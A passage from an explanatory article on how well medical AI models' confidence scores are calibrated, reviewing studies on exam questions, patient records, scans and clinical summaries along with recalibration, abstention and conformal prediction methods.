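The last column shows the ECE each model would have if it reported 100% confidence in every answer, which equals its share of wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's actual ECE was about half its value in that column. The ECE of Gemini 2.5, the second most accurate of the six models, was almost equal to its value in that column.

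Chance also inflates the ECEs considerably, because Boie and colleagues calculated them from 100 questions at a time and then averaged the results over the specialties. With 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.02 if all its scores fell into one group, and about 0.04 if they were split equally among three. The true calibration error of the two best models is therefore probably below 0.06.

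Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The skin disease figure is close to what chance alone could produce, but the models were systematically overconfident in preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues suggest that questions in that specialty may have less clear-cut answers. If the official answer is debatable, a model that confidently gives a different but defensible answer will be counted as overconfident. The study did not control for question difficulty or style, so it can't show whether the specialty itself causes the overconfidence.

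Boie and colleagues also write that an ECE of 0.10 implies confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. This is a mistake, because ECE measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, not the error rate. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10, but it never gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A model that always reports 80% and is right 90% of the time has the same ECE because it is underconfident. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.06 but answered 11.4% of the questions wrongly. To find the rate of confident errors, researchers have to count the wrong answers above some level of confidence, such as 90%.

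Confidence can also match accuracy on average without helping anyone spot the errors. Omar (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 older models on 655 questions from licensing exams, each in three wordings. The models had to divide 100% among the four options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 74%. But its average confidence was 70.5% when it was right and 67.4% when it was wrong, so a doctor could hardly have used the score to decide which answers to check. The largest difference in the article's table was 5.9 percentage points, for Llama-3-70B, although the text gives 5.4 as the largest. Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

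The less accurate models in this test tended to be more confident. GPT-3.5 reported an average confidence of 82% and got 49% of the questions right. GPT-4o averaged 63% and got 74% right, so it was underconfident here, but it was overconfident in the test by Boie and colleagues. The two tests used different questions, but the prompt probably matters too, since a model that has to divide 100% among four options may give some to each. A hospital that measures a model's calibration with one prompt therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

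Newer models seem to be better calibrated, at least outside medicine. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of confidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.198 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.086. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, the ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.110 and then 0.096. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model that is small and cheap, had an ECE of 0.344, the worst in the published results. The human tester had the lowest ECE.

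The two best models in *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both had a Brier score of 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate (83% against 76%), but the confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 was more informative. Its scaled Brier score, calculated with accuracy in place of prevalence, was about 0.44, compared with 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a scaled score of about zero, so it could have done as well by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

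### What exams leave out

An ECE of 0.06 on exam questions is fairly good, but the ECE may be much higher in a clinic. Exam questions always include the right answer, and their writers make sure that the description points to it. A question about our patient might offer lung cancer, tuberculosis, a benign tumour and a scar. Her real doctor has no such list, and her records may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis.

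*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tests models on altered exam questions. In one version, the option "None of the other answers is correct" replaces the right answer. In another, the researchers delete the information needed to answer and add the option "There is not enough information to answer this question," which the prompt mentions. A model that still picks a diagnosis has made a mistake that ordinary exams can't detect. A model's confidence can stay high on such questions while its accuracy falls, so good calibration on the original questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on the altered ones.

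Exams also have a different mix of diseases from the clinic. Examiners choose cases for their teaching value, so a torn aorta may come up as often as a pulled muscle, though it is far rarer in real patients with chest pain. A model whose confidence fits the exam's mix will be too confident about rare diseases in the clinic, for the same reason that a score of 67% from balanced training data can mean a risk below 10%. Most exam tests also average over all diagnoses, and many of the questions concern treatment or basic science, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the model's probabilities for lung cancer are right.

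Models may also have seen the questions before, because both of the large question sets in common use are public. A model that has memorised an answer can be highly confident and right, which improves both its accuracy and its calibration. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in a public quiz and found no significant difference in accuracy between 72 older cases and 22 published in or after February 2025. However, with so few newer cases, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

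### Records of real patients

The clearest warning against relying on exam results comes from a study of 660 patients' records at an American medical centre. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, the journal version of their position paper. They turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. Physicians had established from the charts which patients had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure.

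Neither model's scores distinguished patients with the disease from those without it. The AUROC for this comparison averaged 0.50 for the token probabilities and 0.51 for stated confidence. The patients' data did contain useful information. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on Mistral's internal representation of the same sentences, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 for sepsis. Unlike the language models, that classifier had the advantage of learning from other patients' diagnoses.

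The ECEs give a much more confusing picture:

| Score | Sepsis (43% of patients) | Abnormal rhythm (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier on the raw data | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral, token probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Llama, token probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Mistral, stated confidence | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama, stated confidence | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
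| Llama, stated confidence, with the patient's sex added | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Every patient got a token probability of about 33%, however sick they were. For sepsis, the token probabilities have a lower ECE than the trained classifier only because 33% is fairly close to the 43% of patients who had sepsis. Only 11% of patients had heart failure, so the same score of 33% was much too high for heart failure.

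In the last two rows, Llama's ECE for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01, the lowest in the table, when Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description. Only 11% of the patients had heart failure, so an ECE of 0.77 means that Llama must have reported nearly 90% for a typical patient. Sex is far too weak a predictor of heart failure to explain the drop. More likely, the longer prompt made the model switch from a high figure for nearly everyone to a low one that happened to match the prevalence. A hospital that saw only the ECE of 0.01 would mistakenly think the model was excellent.

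The two models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may interpret laboratory values better, but a low ECE would still be uninformative if their scores hardly varied.

### Difficult scans and photographs

RadLE ("Radiology's Last Exam") is a set of difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. In the first RadLE paper (September 2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported that radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly and the best model about 30%. Two months later, the lab reported 51% accuracy for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for radiology trainees in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

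RadLE 2.0, from 2026, also scores confidence and includes more recent models than the exam studies. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the rules. Each of 16 models diagnosed 200 cases and rated its confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, so full points must be 10 per case.

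The radiologists scored 988.7 points, about what someone would get by answering every case with full confidence and getting 149 right and 51 wrong. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, equivalent by the same measure to 138 right and 62 wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists. Many of the open-weight and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

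The rules reward a model for recognising which answers are more likely wrong than right, but not for reporting accurate probabilities. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which puts the threshold for answering at 50%, as in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. If lower confidence levels only reduce the points gained or lost, a model scores best by reporting full confidence above that threshold and "I don't know" below it. The difference between a 55% and a 95% chance of being right would matter a great deal to a surgeon, but the model's best choice is full confidence in both cases.

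Models' confidence varied little in a test on photographs of skin conditions. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) gave 318 cases to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model listed up to three diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. The average rating for the first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 for all three models, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5.

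These ratings were almost unrelated to how sure the dermatologists were about the same cases. The correlation was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clinic that sent a dermatologist only the cases where the model reported low confidence would therefore miss many of the cases that dermatologists find hard.

Dolphin and Knowles also report that the models were overconfident. When a model gave a rating of 5, at least one of the three dermatologists had listed the same condition in 67% of cases for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. This evidence is weaker because nobody had told the models that 5 out of 5 meant 100%. Dermatologists also disagree with one another. In about a quarter of the comparisons in a harder subset of 78 cases, one dermatologist's list shared no diagnosis with the other two lists.

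Higher ratings went with more agreement. This is consistent with the finding that confidence hardly varied, because the analysis included the second and third diagnoses on each list. If a model always rated its first choice 4, its second 3 and its third 2, agreement would rise with the ratings even though its ratings did not distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) follows confidence through a whole series of scans. Thirteen models started from a short history of a patient with a neurological problem and requested scans one at a time. After each request, they gave four possible diagnoses with probabilities that added up to 100%. At the end, Gemini 3 Flash had 77% of its probability on correct or acceptable diagnoses, GPT-5.4 had 59% and the average model 47%. For MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, it was 18%. (These shares come from converting the published score, which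 adds the probabilities of acceptable diagnoses and subtracts the rest.)

The score in *DDx-TRACE* favours overconfidence, so it does not measure calibration. Suppose one disease is the right answer in 67% of similar cases and another is right in the other 33%. A model that reports exactly these probabilities would score 0.12 on average, while one that reports 100% for the first disease would score 0.34. Gemini 3 Flash, the model that came first, also judged which diagnoses were acceptable. *DDx-TRACE* reports checks of the judge against human experts, but *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that using a judge from the same company as the model can change how safe the model appears.

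A single confidence score can also combine how strongly a model favours its leading diagnosis with how likely it is to submit a diagnosis instead of investigating further. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) measures the two separately as evidence arrives. A model may be about to submit "cancer" while its probabilities for cancer and infection are nearly equal.

### Stated confidence, token probability and agreement between runs

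Token probabilities worked well on exam questions, although they were useless for the hospital patients. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam and compared each model's stated confidence with the token probability of the answer letter it chose. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns divide each model's answers at the token probability that best separated right from wrong, which was between 92% and 100% for these five.

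| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right answers above the cut-off | Right answers below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

Stated confidence was nearly always a multiple of five above 80, and was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. Token probability was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones for all nine models. A hospital could use it to choose which answers a doctor should check first, but would have to find its own cut-off. Bentegeac and colleagues chose their cut-off on the same questions they used to test it, which makes the results look a little better than they would be on new questions.

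The token probabilities ranked answers well but were not calibrated. Llama's cut-off was 99%, and only 59% of its answers below that were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was below 10 percentage points for GPT-4o but above 40 for Phi-3-Mini. Even GPT-4o's confidence scores were little better than giving the same figure for every answer. Its accuracy was 89%, so reporting 89% each time would have given a Brier score of 0.098 (lower is better), compared with 0.10 for its stated confidence and 0.09 for its token probabilities.

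The contrast with the results of Gao and colleagues probably comes from the difference in task. When an exam question has a textbook answer, a high probability for one letter can show that the model has learned that answer. No textbook contains the answer for a particular patient with a certain sodium level and blood pressure. Results also varied between exams, and the AUROC of Phi-3-Mini's token probabilities fell to 0.56 on questions from mainland China. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because the vendors did not provide token probabilities at the time.

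Measuring agreement between repeated runs avoids that obstacle. Han and colleagues ran four models 20 times each on 94 ultrasound quiz cases with five possible answers. They compared the confidence each model stated in its first run with the share of its runs that gave its most common answer.

| Model | First answers correct | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
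| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Agreement was clearly better than stated confidence for ranking only with Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models. Gemini's stated confidence was barely better than chance. For the other three models, the differences are well within what chance could produce with 94 cases. Both measures were overconfident, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. With Gemini, taking the most common of 20 answers gave two fewer correct diagnoses than taking the first answer.

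All four models would also have had better (lower) Brier scores if they had reported their overall accuracy as their confidence in every case. GPT-5 came closest to this baseline, scoring 0.230, compared with 0.221 for reporting 67% every time. GPT-4o scored 0.459, compared with 0.246 for its baseline.

Han and colleagues recommend combining the two measures into a Top Weighted Score, which is the share of runs that gave a particular answer multiplied by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 18 of 20 runs call a nodule malignant with an average confidence of 90%, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The score had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, and its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.36.

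Some of that improvement in ECE follows from the arithmetic. The combined score is the product of two shares, so it is never higher than either of them, and almost any method of lowering an overconfident model's scores will reduce its ECE. The gains in ranking are more interesting but small, from 0.79 to 0.83 for Gemini and from 0.74 to 0.77 for GPT-5. Han and colleagues devised the score on the same 94 cases, and they say it needs testing on others.

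Repeated runs take time. One run of GPT-5 took a little over a minute per case on average, and 20 took about half an hour. Han and colleagues found that around ten runs were enough for stable results, which would take about 16 minutes. That may be acceptable for our patient, whose biopsy is days away, but not in an emergency department.

### Doubt that disappears in summaries

Doctors also express confidence in words, and language models often remove those words when they rewrite a record. The radiologist who read our patient's scan may have written "possible malignancy". If the model writes only "malignancy" in its summary, the next doctor or model to read it starts from a diagnosis that nobody has made.

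*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) measured how often this happens. The 1,200 hospital documents in the study contained 9,184 statements with words such as "no", "likely", "possible" or "unclear". Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, summarised each document for a clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. The table gives the range across the three models. The cautious prompt told the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain.

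| Task and prompt | Findings still mentioned | Of these, same level of certainty | Of these, now definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, ordinary prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, cautious prompt | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Plain language, ordinary prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Plain language, cautious prompt | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini's summaries left out half of the findings and turned about 19% into definite statements. The models made a retained finding sound less certain than the original in only 1% to 2% of cases.

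More than a third of the statements were plain negations such as "no pneumonia", and the published rates combine them with the hedged diagnoses, so the true rate for hedged diagnoses alone could be higher or lower. The researchers identified the original statements with a list of cue words, and two reviewers judged 82% of a sample to be correct. If the researchers used a similar list to check whether the rewritten text was still uncertain, they could have missed plain-language phrases such as "your doctors are still working this out". This may be one reason why the plain-language versions did worse.

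The models seem able to recognise doubt. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 of the statements and asked how certain each one was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. It had the most trouble telling "probable" from "possible", a distinction that can determine whether a patient has a biopsy now or another scan in three months.

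## Tests of recalibration and of withholding uncertain answers

A hospital can still use a model whose scores it finds miscalibrated. It can recalibrate the scores, using patients with known diagnoses to fit a rule that converts each score into a better probability estimate. Or it can use the scores only to decide which cases a clinician should handle instead.

### Four ways to recalibrate

The simplest repair, an intercept shift, adds the same number, a, to the log odds of every score:

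new log odds = log odds of the score + a

The analyst picks the value of *a* that gives the lowest log loss on local patients. In the invented hospital with 1,000 lung patients, *a* is about −1.08, which lowers our patient's log odds from 0.71 to −0.37 and her score from 67% to about 41%.

An intercept shift needs few patients because it estimates only one number, but some of them must have the disease and some must not. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tested repairs on simulated patients in samples of 100 and 500, and counted a repair as failed if everyone in the sample had the same outcome. At a prevalence of 3%, about one in twenty samples of 100 patients contains nobody with the disease.

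A hospital without labelled cases can calculate a from prevalence alone. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a tool that estimates whether an infection will resist antibiotics before the laboratory culture is ready. Its web application lets a hospital enter its own resistance rate, then shifts every prediction by

a = log odds of local prevalence − log odds of training prevalence

This is the earlier prevalence formula, written on the log scale, and it fails under the same conditions. The hospital also has to know the training prevalence and can't substitute the average score of its own patients. In the lung example, the average score was 44.4% and the prevalence was 28.8%. Using those figures would give a = −0.68 instead of −1.08, and our patient's estimated probability would be 51% instead of 41%.

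An intercept shift can't help when scores are too extreme or too timid. Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers usually call Platt scaling, also estimates a slope, b:

new log odds = a + b × log odds of the score

For the lung software, a is −1.01 and b is 0.86. Platt scaling changes our patient's score to 40%, about the same as with the shift alone, but the slope matters more for high scores. A score of 90% becomes 75% with the shift alone and 71% with Platt scaling. Of the patients who scored 90%, 70% had cancer.

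Some programs apply Platt scaling to the score itself instead of its log odds. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) tried both. The log-odds version is safer because it leaves calibrated scores unchanged when a is 0 and b is 1. The other version always maps scores through an S-shaped curve, so it distorts scores that were already calibrated.

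Platt scaling becomes unstable when a model separates patients almost perfectly or when few patients have the outcome. If every patient with the disease scores above every patient without it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the slope b grows without limit. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports both problems, the first with a model whose AUROC was about 0.995 and the second in intensive care data where 8.6% of patients died. Using the same a and b for all patients also can't correct errors that differ between groups. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) therefore fits a separate pair for each diagnosis, which requires enough patients with each one.

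Temperature scaling is meant for classifiers that choose among several diagnoses. It divides every logit by the same positive number, T, before applying softmax:

probability of a diagnosis = e^(its logit ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(logit ÷ T) over all diagnoses

The analyst again picks the T with the lowest log loss on labelled cases. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With our patient's logits of 1.2 and 0.5 and a T of 2, "malignant" falls from 67% to 59%. The diagnosis with the highest logit keeps the highest probability at any T, so accuracy doesn't change.

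Guo and colleagues popularised this method in 2017. On photographs in 100 categories, it reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible method, with a separate weight for every pair of categories, raised the ECE to 0.255 because 5,000 images were far too few to estimate so many weights. However, the images used to fit T came from the same collection as those used to test it.

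Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in prevalence. With two diagnoses, it moves every score closer to 50% or further from it, but never to the other side, so no temperature can turn our patient's 67% into 41%. It also requires the model's score for every diagnosis, and a product may not display them all.

Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the correction except that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The algorithm sorts the patients by score and gives each one a starting value of 1 if she has the disease and 0 if she doesn't. Wherever a patient's value is higher than that of the patient with the next higher score, it merges the two and gives both their average value. It repeats this until the values never fall as the score rises.

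Suppose six patients, from lowest to highest score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second patient's 1 is higher than the third's 0, so the method averages them to 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth patient's 0, so it averages all three to ⅓. The final values are 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. The method therefore assigns a 100% probability to anyone who scores as high as the top two patients, based on those two patients alone.

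Isotonic regression can correct almost any rising calibration curve, but it needs many more patients than Platt scaling. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) compared the two on three models of cancer survival, using about 360 patients to fit each correction. Platt scaling improved the calibration of all three models. After isotonic regression, all three still failed the calibration test in four of five rounds. In the study of hospitalisation risk, both methods worked well for predicted risks up to 50%, but isotonic regression produced artificial steps above that, where there were few patients. Platt scaling is the better choice when only a few hundred labelled cases are available.

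### Why recalibration doesn't improve the ranking

An intercept shift keeps the patients in the same order, and so does Platt scaling as long as b is positive, so neither changes the AUROC. If the software gave a benign nodule 90% and a cancer 67%, the benign nodule will still have the higher score after recalibration.

The other two methods can change the AUROC slightly, although neither adds any information about the patients. Isotonic regression creates ties by giving patients with neighbouring scores the same value. Temperature scaling with three or more diagnoses keeps each patient's diagnoses in the same order but can change which of two patients has the higher confidence.

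Improving the ranking substantially takes new information. Byun and colleagues obtained some by asking a model the same question ten times about a medical image and ten times about a slightly altered copy. From these answers they calculated a score, h, for how likely the model was to be making things up instead of relying on the image. They then fitted a version of Platt scaling with two inputs:

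log odds that the answer is right = a × confidence + b × h + d

The method can give different probabilities to two answers with the same confidence. On questions with free-text answers, it raised the AUROC of InternVL3-8B's stated confidence from 0.61 to 0.74. The average gain across all eight models and both kinds of question was 5.3 percentage points, but on questions with fixed answers the method sometimes made the ranking worse. It needed 100 to 200 labelled questions for stable results, plus 20 extra answers from the model for each new question.

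### Recalibrating stated confidence

Byun and colleagues also tested ordinary recalibration methods. They pooled three public sets of questions about medical images, fitted each method on one part of the data and tested it on another. The table shows the average ECE of stated confidence for three mid-sized models.

| Type of question | Before | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
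| Fixed answers | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Free-text answers | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

When the groups are equal in size instead of width, the remaining error is about 0.10 in all four cases, still a large improvement. Changing the prompt helped much less. The best prompt, which asked for several guesses with a probability for each, reduced the ECE on free-text questions only to 0.356.

Recalibration does not make every score useful. On questions with fixed answers, InternVL3-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Even the best recalibration of such a score would give every answer a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy.

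Another method needs no labelled cases. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted a model with a warning that confident mistakes would be penalised, then challenged its answer. A second language model used the exchange to produce a new confidence score. The average ECE fell from 0.443 to 0.262 for LLaVA-Med, a medical model, and from 0.256 to 0.145 for the best of the four models. The researchers tried six prompt combinations on the same questions, so these results may slightly overstate the improvement. A hospital with labelled cases could do much better with Platt scaling.

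### Training models to report confidence

Developers can train a model to report better confidence scores instead of correcting them afterwards. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, in *Just how sure are you?* They prepared each training question in four versions, pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. A model that got seven of ten right should learn to report about 70%, and less when the image is blacked out.

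Both models were trained on 4,000 questions from the OmniMedVQA set, then tested on new questions from that set and from two others. Each cell shows the figure before training, followed by the figure after training.

| Test questions | MedGemma, ECE | MedGemma, AUROC | Qwen2-VL, ECE | Qwen2-VL, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (as in training) | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.381 → 0.136 | 0.57 → 0.88 |
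| PMC-VQA | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.504 → 0.058 | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.790 → 0.314 | 0.50 → 0.49 |

On the kind of question it had trained on, MedGemma's calibration got slightly worse, though its confidence scores became excellent at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Calibration may have worsened because the training also pulls confidence toward 50% to prevent extreme figures, while the model's accuracy on these questions rose from 70% to 80%.

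On unfamiliar questions, calibration improved greatly, but mostly because the models became less confident overall. On MedXpertQA, neither model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. After training, MedGemma's Brier score there was 0.257, worse than the 0.179 it would have scored by reporting its overall accuracy of 23% every time. On PMC-VQA, its score of 0.243 was only slightly better than the 0.249 it would have scored by always reporting its overall accuracy on that test.

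*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning and measured confidence as the average token probability of the answer. The reward included a bonus equal to the confidence for a right answer and a penalty of half the confidence for a wrong one. On yes-or-no and other fixed-answer questions from the pathology set PathVQA, the ECE fell from 0.326 to 0.020.

Nearly all of that improvement came from better answers. The share of wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 4.5%, and the ECE was close to that share both before and after, as we would expect from a model that is almost always close to 100% confident. The reward encourages such confidence. If an answer has a 67% chance of being right, full confidence gives an average bonus of 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.5, while a confidence of 67% gives only about 0.34. Full confidence gives the highest average bonus whenever the chance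 of being right is above one in three.

In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) describe a model that gives a probability to each of a list of possible answers instead of writing text. They compared it with a model that had the same origin and training images but wrote its answers. They had to reconstruct that second model's probabilities from its tokens.

| Task | ECE, written answers | ECE, probabilities for listed answers |
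|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Measurements from heart and eye images | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The two models were about equally accurate, except that the one with written answers counted cells better. The comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the output format, because OmniMed-Jev also learned from more labels per image. All the test images came from the same sources as the training images. In *MedJev*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran OmniMed-Jev on other question sets, where it classified 95% of children's chest X-rays correctly but answered only 33% of the four-option PMC-VQA questions correctly. They did not measure its calibration on these sets, but few hospitals would rely on its confidence scores without checking them first.

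These results therefore strongly support recalibrating with labelled local patients, but how well calibration transfers to new data is unpredictable. Qwen2-VL's trained confidence had a good ECE of 0.058 on one unfamiliar question set and a poor 0.314 on the other, and nobody could have predicted either result without labelled questions from that set. Byun and colleagues found that their two-input correction worked about as well when fitted on one question set and used on another. But those sets all ask similar questions about similar scans, so transfer between them is easier than transfer from a screening programme to a cancer clinic.

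### Handing uncertain cases to a clinician

A model can also abstain, answering only when its confidence is above a cut-off and leaving the other cases to a clinician. Zhang and colleagues tested this with MedJev, a model that chooses among two to seven given answers. It answered 62.33% of all 36,286 test questions correctly. On the 14.4% of questions where it was most confident, its accuracy was 92.67%.

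The drawback is that clinicians have to handle the other 85.6% of the questions, or about 31,000. MedJev would have answered 57% of these correctly, but it couldn't identify which ones. It would answer the remaining 5,200 or so, about 380 of them wrongly. About 92% of the test questions concern figures from biomedical articles, and the model had trained on questions from the same source. The trade-off between accuracy and workload could be quite different for a hospital's patients.

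To abstain well, a model needs to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, but its scores don't need to be calibrated. If MedJev's scores were all halved, the hospital could halve its cut-off and hand over exactly the same questions. A score shown to a doctor as a probability does need to be calibrated, because she will compare it with her own threshold for acting. RadLE 2.0, the test on difficult scans that penalised confident mistakes, mainly rewarded the ability to abstain.

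A method can be well calibrated but poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On OmniMedVQA, Senoglu and colleagues compared their trained version of MedGemma with SteerConf, a method that asks the untrained model several times with different instructions about how cautious to be. SteerConf had a much better ECE (0.050 against 0.184) but an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for the trained model. Most of SteerConf's scores lay near the model's average accuracy. The trained model is the better choice for a hospital that wants to know which answers to check, and the hospital could then recalibrate its scores on local cases without losing the ranking.

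Abstention also fails to catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, because a clinician who reviews only the referred cases never sees them. To find out how often these mistakes occur, a hospital has to check a sample of the cases that the model answered.

### Sets of diagnoses with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one diagnosis with a confidence score. The hospital chooses a target, such as 90%, and the method guarantees that the set contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average.

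Suppose a hospital has 99 patients with known diagnoses. For each one, it calculates how far the model was from complete confidence in the truth:

error score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis

It sorts the 99 error scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%. The software gave our patient a 67% probability of lung cancer, 17% of a scar, 10% of a benign tumour and 6% of anything else, so her set is "lung cancer or scar".

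This works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the hospital ranks her error score with the other 99. She has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if she is, her set includes the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. However, poor probabilities make the sets longer, and a set containing nearly every possible diagnosis would meet the guarantee but be useless for diagnosis.

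A shortlist built directly from the model's probabilities has no such guarantee. To reach 90% for our patient, the list would need lung cancer, scar and benign tumour, whose probabilities add up to 94%. But that list contains the true diagnosis 94% of the time only if the probabilities are right. Tang and Chen make this distinction for their own model, whose shortlists became shorter. A shorter list shows that the model concentrates its probability on fewer diagnoses, but not that they include the true one.

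The 90% is an average over patients, so it does not mean our patient has a 90% chance of having one of the two diagnoses on her list. Coverage can be much worse for some groups. If 10% of patients have cancer, the sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the patients without cancer but only 45% of those with it, and average coverage would still be 90%. Hospitals can calculate separate cut-offs for each group, though this requires more labelled patients. The guarantee also fails if the new patients differ from the 99, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner or receives different referrals.

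### What a limited number of labels can guarantee

A related method guarantees a limit on the error rate among the answers a model may give without review. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested how much this achieves with a realistic number of labelled cases, using five general-purpose models, nine confidence measures and three sets of questions about medical images. For each, they looked for a confidence cut-off that would, with 95% certainty, keep the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit. "Certified coverage" in their study is the share of answers accepted at that cut-off, not the share of sets that contain the truth.

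The error limit was 20%, which is already high for medicine. With about 1,000 labelled questions from the radiology set SLAKE and a single cut-off shared by all five models, the best existing confidence measure certified 11.5% of answers. No cut-off qualified on the pathology set PathVQA. Results for individual models varied widely. On SLAKE, the best measure for each of the three most accurate models certified about half of that model's answers.

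The labels can also be used to train a new confidence measure. The researchers trained one on half of 1,000 SLAKE labels and set the cut-off with the other half, which raised the certified share for the same type of measure from 6.8% to 37.6%. But when there are few labels, splitting them can lower the certified share. For Qwen3-VL-8B with 500 labels, using all of them to set the cut-off certified 48.7% of answers, while splitting them certified 5.1%.

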